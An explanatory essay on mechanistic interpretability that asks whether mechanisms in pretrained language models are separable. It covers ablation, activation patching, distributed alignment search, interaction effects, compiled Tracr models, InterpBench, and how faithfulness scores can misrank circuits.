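# How separable are the mechanisms of pretrained language models, and can synthetic test systems reveal them?

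## What a separable mechanism is, and how one tests for it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Researchers in the field often describe a language model as a set of mechanisms, such as one that picks the right name to finish a sentence and another that adds two numbers. If this description is right, an engineer could repair or remove one mechanism without affecting the other. It is still an open question whether it is right for pretrained models, which are trained on general text and whose mechanisms nobody specified. The question is difficult partly because researchers use "separate" to mean different things, and so test for different things.

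### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long vector of numbers for each token position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe this vector, the residual stream, as a shared channel that every layer reads from and adds to. Attention heads and MLP layers do the adding. An attention head moves information from earlier token positions to later ones. An MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time and passes the vector through a nonlinear function. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the stream at any depth is a plain sum:

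residual stream = token embedding + outputs of all attention heads so far + outputs of all MLP layers so far

A token enters the network as a vector called its embedding. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for each possible next token.

Later heads and MLP layers apply nonlinear functions to the sum of the components' outputs, so the effect of one component's output can depend on what another has added. The components therefore can't be assumed to contribute independently just because their outputs are summed.

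Given the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a decent language model gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John". The *mechanism* of this behaviour is the parts of the network that causally produce the preference, and the way they act together. The activations (the numbers that flow through the network on a given input) have to hold somewhere the information that John has appeared twice. Information held at a given point is a *state*, and the path through heads and layers by which it reaches the output is a *route*. A *circuit* is a subset of the components and connections that a researcher proposes as the mechanism. Such proposals are usually incomplete. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

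### Testing by intervention

To test whether two mechanisms are separate, one has to change something inside the network and look at the output, because comparing activations cannot settle the question. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) makes this point about studies that correlate language models with brain activity, which show that the representations are similar but not whether the processing stages behind them are separable.

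The crudest change is an *ablation*, which replaces a component's output with zero, with its average over many inputs, or with its value on some other input. The researcher compares task performance before and after. For the Mary sentence, the usual measure is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

An *interchange intervention*, a form of activation patching, is more specific than an ablation. The researcher runs the network on a source input, copies one internal state into a run on a base input, and checks whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. If a head carries information about which name is repeated, then copying its output from a sentence in which Mary appears twice should push the answer towards "John". A successful interchange is evidence about what the head carries, whereas an ablation could only show that the behaviour depends on the head.

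Both techniques depend on what the researcher substitutes for the original value. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues note in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the counterfactual input largely defines the task. If that input replaces a name with a random one, the experiment examines how the model chooses the correct name over a random name, not how it produces the correct name.

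To judge a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure what remains. Mueller and colleagues define this *faithfulness* as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m(N) is the score of the full network, m(C) the score with everything outside circuit C ablated, and m(∅) the score with every component ablated. Suppose the full network has a logit difference of 4, the fully ablated one 0.5, and the circuit alone 3.3. Then f = 2.8/3.5 = 0.8. At 0 the circuit recovers nothing, and at 1 it matches the full network. The value can exceed 1 if the ablation happens to remove components that were pushing against the right answer. One can also run the circuit for one task on the inputs of another. The result, *cross-task faithfulness*, indicates how well a circuit found for one behaviour supports a different one.

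However, a circuit's faithfulness score depends on how it is measured. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that small, reasonable-looking changes in the procedure often shift the score significantly. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) warn in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that the choice of ablation can even reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods.

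### Three meanings of "separable"

Two mechanisms are separable if changing or removing either one doesn't change what the other does. Researchers test for this in at least three ways, which may not all measure the same property.

The most literal test is whether the mechanisms use different components, which one can check by comparing their circuits. For example, the circuits for names and addition are separate in this sense if they share few heads and layers.

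A more demanding test is whether removing mechanism A reduces the model's performance by the same amount when B is present as when B is gone. This requires ablating A alone, B alone, and both together.

Two mechanisms can also share all their components and still keep their information separate. A layer that holds 768 numbers per position can encode one variable along some directions in that space and another variable along others, even though every neuron takes part in both. Each set of directions spans a *subspace*. Ablating whole layers or neurons would not reveal this division, because it damages both variables at once.

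*Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), looks for such subspaces. The researcher starts with a proposed algorithm that has explicit variables, such as whether two objects are equal. DAS takes the network's activations on a base input and a source input, rotates both with the same matrix, copies some of the rotated dimensions from source to base, rotates back, and runs the rest of the network. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation, with the network's weights frozen, so that the output matches the algorithm's output after the corresponding swap as often as possible. The share of swaps on which the two outputs match is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. The researcher chooses the size of the subspace in the original method, while Boundless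 DAS, introduced in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns it. DAS uses a rotation as its *alignment map*, the function that matches activations to variables. More flexible maps have other problems.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this order of work "what-then-where", because the researcher first hypothesizes a variable and then looks for where the model represents it. DAS can therefore only confirm or reject variables that somebody has thought of.

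A toy network from Geiger and colleagues shows what the rotation achieves. The network computes the logical AND of two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the input pair rotated by 20 degrees. The network adds their values, subtracts 1.8, and outputs "true" if the result is positive, which gives the correct answer for all four inputs. To test whether the first neuron represents the first input, we can run the network on (0, 1) but replace that neuron's value with its value from a run on (1, 1). If it did represent the first input, the network would now output "true". But the copied value is 0.60 and the other neuron stays at 0.94, so the result after subtracting 1.8 is −0.26 and the output is "false". The swap fails because each neuron mixes the two inputs. Undoing the rotation gives two coordinates that each equal one input. Swapping the first coordinate instead of the first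 neuron gives +0.08, and the network outputs "true", as it should.

The effect also appears in networks that learned their task from data. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network on two pairs of objects to judge whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. DAS found subspaces for "the left pair is equal" and "the right pair is equal" with an accuracy of up to 1.00 in the network's first layer. A brute-force search over groups of whole neurons reached only 0.60, where chance is about 0.5.

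### When two effects do not add up

For the causal sense of separability it helps to have a number. Let m be performance on a task, and let A and B be two routes that a researcher can ablate. The *interaction* between them is

I = m(full) − m(without A) − m(without B) + m(without both)

Three invented cases show how it behaves.

| Arrangement of the routes | Full | Without A | Without B | Without both | I |
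|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds its own share | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Either one suffices | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| The task requires both | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

The difference m(full) − m(without A) is how much m drops when A is removed from the intact model, and m(without B) − m(without both) is how much m drops when A is removed after B. I is the difference between these two drops, so it is zero exactly when the effect of removing A does not depend on whether B is present.

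In the redundant case, the model still does the task if A is removed while B is in place, but fails if B has been removed too. Even if the two routes are physically as separate as possible, running through entirely different heads in different layers, a researcher who ablates components one at a time and keeps only those that matter will keep neither, and may conclude that neither route exists. This is a practical concern because GPT-2 small, a much-studied model from 2019, contains *backup heads*, whose contribution appears or increases when the heads that normally do the job are ablated. We also can't tell from I = −1 what B was doing before A was removed. B may have been producing the same answer all along, or it may have become active only after A was removed. To distinguish these cases, we have to measure B's own output with and without A.

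Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive the same four-term expression for the case where A is a single component and B is everything that bypasses it. They prove that two common ways of measuring a component's importance differ by exactly this amount. One puts a corrupted value into an otherwise clean run, and the other puts a clean value into an otherwise corrupted run. On name completion in GPT-2 medium, the two methods' rankings of the attention heads had a correlation of only 0.15. On a subject–verb agreement task, where the clean and corrupted prompts differ in a single word, the correlation was as high as 0.996. Their upper bound on the size of the interaction explains the contrast. The bound is the change in the component, times the change in the bypass, times the curvature of the computation downstream. A small interaction may therefore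 mean that the mechanisms are independent, or only that the intervention was small.

Two routes can also look independent because of a third. If A, B and C can each do the job alone, removing A, B or both leaves performance at 1, so I = 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, study a task that requires three parts jointly. The output is the parity of three binary inputs, that is, whether the number of ones is odd. Accuracy is 1 with all three inputs intact, and scrambling any of them lowers it to 0.5. With C intact, the interaction of A and B is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = +0.5. With C already scrambled, it is 0. Aghilar and colleagues prove that standard pairwise scores here either are zero for every pair or spread the three-way effect across the pairs. They instead measure the gain from adding each part in every possible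 context, and keep the smallest gain, the largest, and the gain when the part stands alone. The difficulty is the amount of computation, because n parts have 2ⁿ combinations.

I also depends on the scale of m. If A and B each multiply accuracy by a factor, the four values might be 1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.24. I is then 0.24 on raw accuracy but exactly zero on the logarithm of accuracy. Sign conventions also vary. The pairwise term in Vaidvanathan and colleagues has the opposite sign to I. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) subtracts the sum of the single effects from the joint effect and treats a negative difference as redundancy. Under that convention, the pair in the table's last row would count as redundant, although neither route can replace the other.

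Mechanisms can pass one test of separability and fail another, so a claim that two mechanisms are separable is hard to interpret without knowing which test it rests on. The redundant routes use different components but fail the causal test. The AND network holds its inputs in perfectly distinct subspaces, but it also fails the causal test, because on the input (1, 1) setting either coordinate to 0 changes the answer to "false", so I = +1. Conversely, two variables could sit in one layer and contribute additively to the output. They would pass the causal test but fail the component test, since ablating the layer removes both.

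### Single and double dissociation

So far A and B have served the same task. When they serve different tasks, researchers borrow an experimental design from the study of brain injury. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes how clinical neuropsychology historically mapped the brain by observing how damage to one place impaired language.

Suppose ablating A lowers accuracy on a grammar test from 90% to 40% but on a reasoning test only from 90% to 88%. This is a single dissociation, and it may only show that the grammar test is more sensitive to any damage of that size. Now suppose ablating B lowers reasoning to 45% but grammar only to 87%. This double dissociation rules out the most obvious alternative to the claim that A and B have different functions, because a difference in the tests' general fragility can't explain both results. As a further safeguard,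 Barez and colleagues recommend comparing each ablation with the removal of a random set of components of the same size.

Two tasks may share many components even when ablations show a double dissociation. Both may depend on an early stage that neither ablation removed. A shared component may also have a backup, so ablating it would impair performance on neither task.

### What researchers expect to find

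The expectation that pretrained models have distinct parts comes partly from brain research. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) starts from the finding that certain brain regions respond selectively to language, and observes that a similar division in a language model could arise either by design or through training. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) offers the most direct support. Its experiments, on six models and 46 tasks, ablated neurons selected for one task and measured performance on each of the others (2,070 ordered pairs). Removing neurons needed for the language tasks introduced errors of syntax and word form but largely preserved reasoning. Removing neurons for physical reasoning led to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. This is the pattern of a double dissociation, although this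 part of the evidence comes from a qualitative reading of the outputs.

Others expect the computation to be entangled. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* ablated model components and sorted the damaged output into the categories that clinicians use for aphasia, the loss of language after brain injury or disease. It isolated circuits for particular language functions, but the profiles of damage overlapped heavily, so the study gives some support to both views.

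The answer may also depend on the level of description, as it does in the AND network. A second experiment by Geiger and colleagues shows this in BERT, a pretrained language model, after further training to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Using DAS, they found a subspace that matched, with 100% accuracy, a variable for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". When they searched inside that subspace, what had looked like one variable split almost perfectly (0.97 to 0.98) into representations of the two words. The same kind of search inside the "left pair is equal" subspace of their smaller network did no better than chance, so not every such subspace has a finer division.

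### What a synthetic test system can and cannot settle

Nobody knows the true mechanisms of a pretrained model. If a method finds that they are entangled, the model may be entangled or the method may be poor, and the result alone cannot distinguish the two. A *synthetic test system* is a model that researchers build or train so that they know its mechanism in advance. Knowing the true circuit lets them measure not only faithfulness but also precision (the share of the proposed connections that belong to the circuit) and recall (the share of the circuit's connections that the method found). Mueller and colleagues trained such a model for name completion and used it alongside pretrained ones.

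One can also test a search method on a network known to have no learned mechanism. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on networks with random weights, which performed at chance on the equality task. The search could not raise interchange accuracy in small networks, but it could in networks whose hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input. A high score from a flexible search over a very wide layer is therefore weaker evidence of a learned mechanism than it looks.

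Pretrained models may not resemble a synthetic system, and there is reason to doubt that their interactions are similar. Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined 129 models made with Tracr, a compiler that turns a small program into transformer weights. In 99 of them, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and input pair. The compiler gives each program variable its own directions in the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so effects mostly add. Ablating one component at a time will work well on models like these, but that is no evidence of how well it works on a model with backup heads.

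## Transformers built with a known circuit

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár et al., 2023) compares interpretability researchers to lens makers who have never been able to test a microscope on a familiar object. The Tracr compiler, which was used to build the 129 models mentioned above, makes such tests possible because researchers can check their explanation of each model against its source program.

### From program to weights

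The programs are in RASP, a language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav published in 2021. Its instructions correspond roughly to the parts of a transformer. An elementwise operation changes the value at each position without looking at the others, as an MLP layer does. A select-aggregate operation chooses which positions each position should read and averages what it finds there, as an attention head does. The main example in *Tracr* computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

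```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input "xacx", `is_x` is 1, 0, 0, 1. For each position, the selector `prevs` picks out that position and everything before it. Averaging `is_x` over those positions gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

Tracr compiles this in six steps. It draws the program as a graph that runs from the tokens and positions to `frac_prevs`. It works out the values each variable can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the input length are finite. It then translates each operation separately. The test for "x" becomes an MLP layer that acts as a lookup table. The select-aggregate pair becomes one attention head, where `prevs` fixes which positions the head reads and `aggregate` fixes what it copies from them. Next, a heuristic assigns these blocks to layers so that every variable exists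 before anything reads it. Tracr then builds the residual stream by giving each variable directions that no other variable uses anywhere in the network. Finally, it writes out the weight matrices.

The finished model has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, including the token's identity, its position, a start marker and a constant 1. The variables `is_x` and `frac_prevs` take one dimension each. Tracr models alternate attention and MLP layers and always begin with attention, so this one has four layers, of which the first and last do nothing. The second layer, an MLP, writes `is_x`, and the third, an attention layer, writes `frac_prevs`. At the "c" in "xacx", the attention head attends equally to "x", "a" and "c", reads their `is_x` values of 1, 0 and 0, and writes their average, 1/3.

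The compiler can't combine two selectors with "and" or "or", and its models lack the rescaling step (layer normalisation) of ordinary transformers. Lindner and colleagues still compiled programs for every task in the RASP paper, after rewriting a few of them.

### What compression does to a compiled model

A compiled model wastes dimensions, because each variable keeps its own directions in the residual stream even when they are no longer needed. To make the model more realistic, Lindner and colleagues compressed the stream with a single matrix, W, which maps it to fewer dimensions whenever a layer writes to it and maps it back whenever a layer reads from it. They trained only W, using gradient descent, and left all other weights as the compiler had set them. The loss penalised differences between the compressed and original models in both their final outputs and the outputs of each layer.

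The token-counting model worked essentially as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. Because Lindner and colleagues knew what each of the original dimensions meant, they could see how W had compressed them. In a version with 8 dimensions, the token "x", `is_x` and `frac_prevs` mostly kept their own dimensions. W discarded the tokens "a", "b" and "c", which make no difference to the answer. The positions were stored in overlapping directions. This is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, and it does little harm here because a token is only ever at one position. The token "x" and `is_x` also shared some directions, since they carry nearly the same information. Swapping `is_x` in the compressed model would therefore partly disturb the record of the token, which would not happen in the original model.

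Compression changed a second program more. This program sorts a list of distinct numbers by counting how many others are smaller than each number and moving the number to that position. The compiled model stores the target position as a *one-hot* code, which has one dimension per position and a 1 in the target's dimension. After compression the model still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals, where 1 means the same direction, even though the loss explicitly rewarded matching them. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the target position, which the compressed model appears to store as a single number. Anyone who graded an interpretability method on this model against the compiler's annotations would mark a correct description of the new encoding as an error.

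The uncompressed models keep a valid answer key but look very little like trained networks. According to *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024), most of their weights and activations are zero, no features are in superposition, and the task occupies only a small part of the activations. (Models trained under a sparsity constraint also have mostly zero weights, but their mechanism is learned in training.) Compression does not remove the problem, because components that were entirely zero stay zero. Settings for circuit-finding methods, such as how large an effect must be to count, may suit a Tracr model but not a trained one.

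### Training ordinary weights to follow a circuit

InterpBench is a collection of transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained by gradient descent to implement circuits chosen in advance. They adapted *interchange intervention training* (IIT), which Geiger and others proposed in 2022. IIT requires a high-level model, which is the desired circuit, and a low-level model, which is the transformer to be trained. For most of InterpBench, the high-level model is a Tracr transformer. Before training, Gupta and colleagues map each attention head in the circuit to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new transformer, and each MLP layer to the MLP layer at the same depth.

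Each training step draws a base input, a source input and one node of the circuit, and performs the same interchange intervention on that node and on the matching component of the transformer. The loss is the difference between the two results:

IIT loss = Σ Loss(circuit's output after the swap, transformer's output after the matching swap)

IIT trains a network to represent a variable in a place researchers choose beforehand, whereas DAS, described in the previous section, searches an already trained network for where the variable might be.

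A weakness of IIT is that it never intervenes on components that match no circuit node. In an invented example, the circuit computes 3x + 2, and the transformer has three components that hold 3x, x² and −x². The transformer outputs their sum plus 2, and only the 3x component matches a circuit node. For x = 1 the output is 5, as it should be. Copying the 3x component's value from a run on x = 2 changes the output to 8, which matches the circuit under the same intervention, so the IIT loss is zero. But copying only the x² component from that run also gives 8 (3 + 4 − 1 + 2), when the output should have stayed at 5. The circuit is therefore an incomplete description of this network, and IIT cannot detect this.

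*Strict* interchange intervention training (SIIT) therefore adds a second loss. It picks a component outside the circuit, copies its value from a source run into a base run, and penalises any departure from the correct answer for the base input:

strictness loss = Σ Loss(correct output for the base input, transformer's output after swapping an outside component)

A third loss trains the model to answer correctly when nothing is swapped. Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main models until, on a separate validation set, every swap inside the circuit had the predicted effect and every swap outside it had none.

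The October 2025 revision of InterpBench contains 86 transformers. For 85 of them, the circuit comes from a RASP program. GPT-4 wrote 26 of these programs from a few examples, and the other 59 come from TracrBench, which Thurnherr and Scheurer assembled in 2024 with help from language models. The last model follows a simplified version of the published circuit for name completion. All the models are small, with up to four attention heads per layer, so some heads can lie outside the circuit. Training usually took one to eight hours on a single GPU.

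The extra loss reduced the influence of components outside the circuit. In models trained with plain IIT, many of these components affected the output. In the 16 main SIIT models, swapping an outside component never changed more than 9% of outputs, and for the great majority of components it changed none. Replacing a component's activation with its average value gave similar results.

Zero ablation, by contrast, changed 75% of one model's outputs for the median component outside the circuit. The strictness loss allows this because a component that adds the same value on every input passes the swap test, even though removing that constant can disrupt the components downstream. Gupta and colleagues concede that their circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. They could not explain every case by constants, and a few components outside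 the circuit remain poorly understood.

The strictness loss also tests only one outside component at a time. When Gupta and colleagues ablated all of them together, accuracy fell sharply in some models, mainly those that output a number instead of a category. In one such model, only 28.9% of the outputs stayed within 0.1 of the original, although 84.1% stayed within 0.25. The strict tolerance explains part of the drop, and another part may arise because so many simultaneous ablations push the activations into ranges that never occurred in training. A drop would also be expected if the outside components interact, in the sense of the previous section. Calling these circuits "known" is therefore slightly generous, since we know only how the models respond to the swaps they were trained on.

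### How lifelike the models are, and which methods find their circuits

Gupta and colleagues checked realism by comparing each kind of model with a "natural" one, a small transformer that learned the same task by ordinary training. In one check, on the token-counting task, the spread of values in an MLP weight matrix was much closer to the natural model's in the SIIT model than in the Tracr model.

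For the other check they used *Automatic Circuit DisCovery* (ACDC), a method that works backwards from the output and discards each connection whose removal changes the result by less than a threshold. They ran it on all three kinds of model at many thresholds, ablated the connections it discarded, and recorded the remaining accuracy. On 11 randomly chosen tasks, the accuracies of the SIIT models correlated more closely with those of the natural models than the accuracies of the Tracr models did. Plain IIT models did slightly better still, though by too little to matter. These checks suggest that SIIT models resemble other small transformers trained on one algorithmic task, but they don't show how closely SIIT models resemble a pretrained language model.

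With an answer key in hand, one can score a discovery method directly. Gupta and colleagues measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen connection of the true circuit above a randomly chosen connection outside it. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They tested five methods:

- ACDC;
- edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once;
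- EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages gradients at several points to get a better estimate;
- subnetwork probing, which learns by gradient descent which components to keep;
- an edgewise version of subnetwork probing, which learns the same for connections.

ACDC and EAP-IG performed best, with no statistically significant difference between them. Edgewise subnetwork probing was a close third, significantly worse than ACDC but not significantly worse than EAP-IG. The original version of subnetwork probing did clearly worse than ACDC (p ≈ 0.0004), and plain EAP performed poorly. Earlier comparisons, which relied largely on circuits worked out by hand, had found ACDC and subnetwork probing about equally good. Such circuits are a questionable standard. Gupta and colleagues give an example from GPT-2 small, where some heads outside the published name-completion circuit affect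 the output more than some heads inside it.

However, the ranking may partly reflect how the models were made. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in SIIT models are very small, possibly because training continued until every swap gave a perfect result. This would handicap gradient-based methods like plain EAP. They describe InterpBench as a worst case, so that a method that fails on it cannot be trusted on a large model. But if EAP fails because of vanishing gradients that a pretrained model wouldn't have, its failure on InterpBench is weak evidence of how it would perform on one.

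### When the worse circuit gets the better score

Researchers usually don't know a model's true circuit, so they choose among candidates by faithfulness, and many search methods use faithfulness to decide what to keep. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether faithfulness identifies the better of two circuits, using ten InterpBench models and four published circuits in pretrained models. Three of the published circuits are from GPT-2 small, for completing names, completing years and forming acronyms. The fourth completes Python docstrings in a four-layer attention-only model.

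They ablated all connections outside each circuit, using the signal from another prompt (*resampling*), the average signal over many prompts, or zero, and took two measurements. Faithfulness, F, is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ:

F = −(average KL divergence of the circuit's output distribution from the full model's)

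The other measurement, Q, is the share of answers on which the circuit agrees with the full model, including the full model's mistakes. For the year task, Q is instead how often the completed year is later than the starting year. Geng and colleagues measured Q on a separate set of prompts and under resampling, whatever replacement they used for F. Two circuits of equal size are *misranked* if the one with the higher Q has the lower F.

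To keep search methods out of it, they made candidates by editing. Starting from the published or known circuit, they removed some connections and added the same number from outside. The edits ranged from a single connection to 75% of the circuit, with 30 random versions at each level. For the year task, known as Greater-Than, this gave 180 edited circuits of 235 connections each, and 16,110 possible pairs. A typical prompt would be "The war lasted from 1732 to 17", where any ending above 32 counts as correct. These are the results:

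| Replacement used for F | Edited circuit misranked against the published one | Two edited circuits misranked | Average loss in Q for two edited circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 3 of 180 (1.7%) | 708 of 16,110 (4.4%) | 1.21 points |
| Average | 3 of 180 (1.7%) | 997 of 16,110 (6.2%) | 1.09 points |
| Zero | 100 of 180 (55.6%) | 8,595 of 16,110 (53.4%) | 25.52 points |

The last column gives the difference in Q, for misranked pairs only, between the circuit that should have scored higher and the one that did. With resampling, errors are fairly rare and the difference is small. With zero ablation, the score picks the better circuit less than half the time, and a wrong choice loses a quarter of the answers on average. Of the 30 circuits with half the published connections swapped for others, 26 scored higher than the published circuit. Circuits with this many swaps gave a valid year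 only about 56% of the time, compared with 99.67% for the published circuit.

Across all tasks, resampling misranked between 0.7% and 16.3% of edited pairs on the InterpBench models and between 4.4% and 7.8% on the pretrained ones. Zero ablation was usually much worse, misranking up to 70.2%. Other scores don't solve the problem. With the logit difference as F instead of the KL divergence, zero ablation misranks fewer Greater-Than pairs (24.6%), but its rate for name completion rises from 19.5% to 78.7%.

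Geng and colleagues then turned to circuits that real methods had found. They ran ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and edgewise subnetwork probing 30 times each on every task, forced all outputs to the size of the reference circuit, and compared pairs found by the same method. With resampling, the misranking rates were:

| Method | Pretrained tasks | InterpBench |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 7.2% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 2.5% |
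| ACDC | 20.6% | 8.4% |
| Edgewise subnetwork probing | 13.2% | 16.2% |

The misranking rates depend on how much the candidate circuits differ, so this table does not rank the methods or prove that the score works better on InterpBench. On seven of the ten InterpBench tasks, the circuits from EAP-IG agreed with the full model 100% of the time on average, so they tied, and ties count as pairs that are not misranked. On the pretrained tasks, EAP-IG mostly produced good circuits that differed only slightly, which made them easy to put in the wrong order.

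### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to *context distortion*. During the test, the components inside a circuit still run, but their inputs include the replaced signals. Suppose a neuron in the circuit outputs max(0, u + v − 1), where u comes from the circuit and v is a background signal from outside it that is always close to 1. In the intact model, u = 0.6 gives an output of about 0.6. Setting v to zero makes the output zero, so the neuron looks useless even though the mechanism depends on it. A rival circuit that does not depend on v would then score better, even if it is a worse account of the intact model. Resampling v would avoid this problem because v would stay near 1.

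If replaced signals cause the errors, restoring some of the original ones should correct them. Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs from the discovery experiment that differed in Q by at least half a point and were misranked on two separate sets of prompts. They then restored the intact model's signals on the same random subset of excluded connections in both circuits and recomputed F. They had divided the connections into groups, and they tried ten subsets at each of five sizes, from 80% down to 5% of the groups. They counted a repair only if the same subset corrected the order on both sets of prompts.

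They found a repair for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that resampling had misranked. In 60 cases, a subset at the 5% level was enough, typically one group of 17 connections. A few signals can therefore determine which of two circuits looks more faithful.

It is harder to say whether distortion caused the original errors. If two scores are nearly equal and the search can try up to 50 random changes, there is a good chance that at least one will reverse their order. The repair also had to work on new prompts, which rules out flukes of particular prompts, but the restored signals might simply favour one circuit rather than correct a distortion. The obvious control would be to run the same search on correctly ordered pairs and see how often it reverses them. Geng and colleagues state that they ran no matched random controls and did not test whether the location of the restored signals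 matters. The restored signals may also supply information that the circuit would not have computed on its own.

### Does the disagreement prove that the score is wrong?

The study judges which circuit is better by Q, which is itself the result of an intervention. When F also uses resampling, both numbers come from circuits running in the same altered context, so any distortion affects both. The two measures use different prompts, and F compares the whole output distribution while Q compares only the top answer.

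Q and F can disagree for reasons that have nothing to do with context. Suppose the full model gives two answers probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. Circuit W gives them 0.49 and 0.51, and circuit B gives them 0.90 and 0.10. Only B favors the same answer as the model, so it has the higher Q. But the KL divergence is about 0.0008 for W and 0.49 for B, so W has the far better F. The pair counts as misranked, though most people would say that W is the more accurate copy. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures can disagree when the answers are almost equally likely, but reply that what matters is whether the losses are substantial in practice.

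Under resampling, most misrankings cause only a small loss in Q. Geng and colleagues used 100 test prompts with three donor prompts each, so on a task with one answer per prompt, Q is based on 300 answers and each is worth a third of a point. Among the discovered circuits for the pretrained tasks, the median loss in a misranked pair was 0.67 points, or two answers, and only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs lost five points or more. Since the counts include every difference in Q, some of the 13.2–24.4% is probably noise that another sample of prompts would reverse. Losses of five points or more make up a larger share of the misrankings among the edited circuits (333 of 2,879 on the pretrained tasks).

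When F uses zero ablation and Q uses resampling, the two measures put the circuit in different contexts. Their disagreement directly shows that the two kinds of ablation rank circuits differently, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* warned. To decide which ablation is at fault, we need a standard that depends on neither, which a known circuit should provide. If we compare edited circuits only with the known circuits of the ten InterpBench models, resampling misranked 50 of 1,769 pairs, and the preferred circuit never lost as much as five points. Zero ablation misranked 539, and in 364 of those the preferred circuit lost five points or more.

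In practice, this result is probably a good reason to avoid zero ablation, but the test is biased towards resampling. The InterpBench models learned their circuits from interchange interventions, which are a form of resampling. Nothing in their training discouraged components outside the circuit from adding constants that the circuit then relies on. Resampling tends to preserve such constants, while zero ablation destroys them. Judging by the models' numbers, none of the ten is among the 16 that Gupta and colleagues examined in detail. Zero ablation failed just as badly for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, where this objection doesn't apply, but the standard there is a circuit that people worked out by hand.

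The ten models also show that Q has little to do with the true mechanism. On nine of them, the circuits that EAP-IG found agreed with the full model more often, on average, than the known circuit of the same size, and on the tenth both reached 100%. On one model, circuits in which three quarters of the true connections had been replaced still agreed 90% of the time. A circuit can therefore score better on Q than the true one. Geng and colleagues acknowledge this in their limitations, where they claim only a failure to rank circuits by behaviour, not a failure to identify the mechanism.

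When two circuits are the same size and have nearly equal faithfulness scores, there is little reason to believe that the higher-scoring one is the better explanation. If the scores come from zero ablation, even a much higher score may belong to the worse explanation.

### What a good score permits one to conclude

A high score for recovering a known circuit's connections shows that a discovery method works on a small transformer with one task and a circuit that training has isolated from everything else. Lindner and colleagues call success on compiled models a "minimum bar", and the same holds for success on InterpBench. A high faithfulness score instead shows that a circuit reproduces the model's outputs when a particular kind of signal replaces the rest of the network, which many different circuits may do.

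Neither result applies to a model with backup heads, because InterpBench training removes that kind of redundancy. If a head outside the circuit restored the old answer whenever a swap changed a circuit component, the output would not match the swap, and the IIT loss would rise.

The models also provide little evidence about whether two mechanisms can be separated, because each implements a single algorithm. Gupta and colleagues suggest training models that implement many circuits at once. Researchers could then remove one known mechanism from such a model and measure the effect on another.

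## Controlled routing, from a toy model to GPT-2 and Qwen

Pretrained models offer a partial substitute for models built with many known circuits. In GPT-2, for example, a researcher can put a control signal at a known position in the prompt and follow its effects. Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Fixed-Interface State Transfer Reveals Reuse in Controlled Routing*, using *routing* tasks, in which the signal determines which of several operations the model applies to the rest of the prompt. They tested whether copying the resulting state into another prompt, at one fixed place, makes the model switch operations. If it does, the choice of operation is separable from the operands in the sense that one can change the operation without changing the operands.

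### Donors, receivers and controls

The test uses two prompts, a *donor* on which the model applies the right operation and a *receiver* on which it does not. In an interchange intervention, Lu and colleagues copy a state from the donor's run into the receiver's run and measure routing accuracy. Routing accuracy appears to score the choice of operation rather than the arithmetic, since chance is one in three when there are three operations.

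With many layers and positions to try, the best one may look good by luck, so Lu and colleagues split their prompts into a *support* set and a *query* set. They choose the place, the attention heads and all thresholds on the support set, then evaluate once on the query set. The split prevents tuning on the test data, but it can't rule out that other places would also work. In a rule-selection task from their appendix, 8,896 candidates passed the selection stage, and their scores on outside data ranged from 23 to 31 out of 32.

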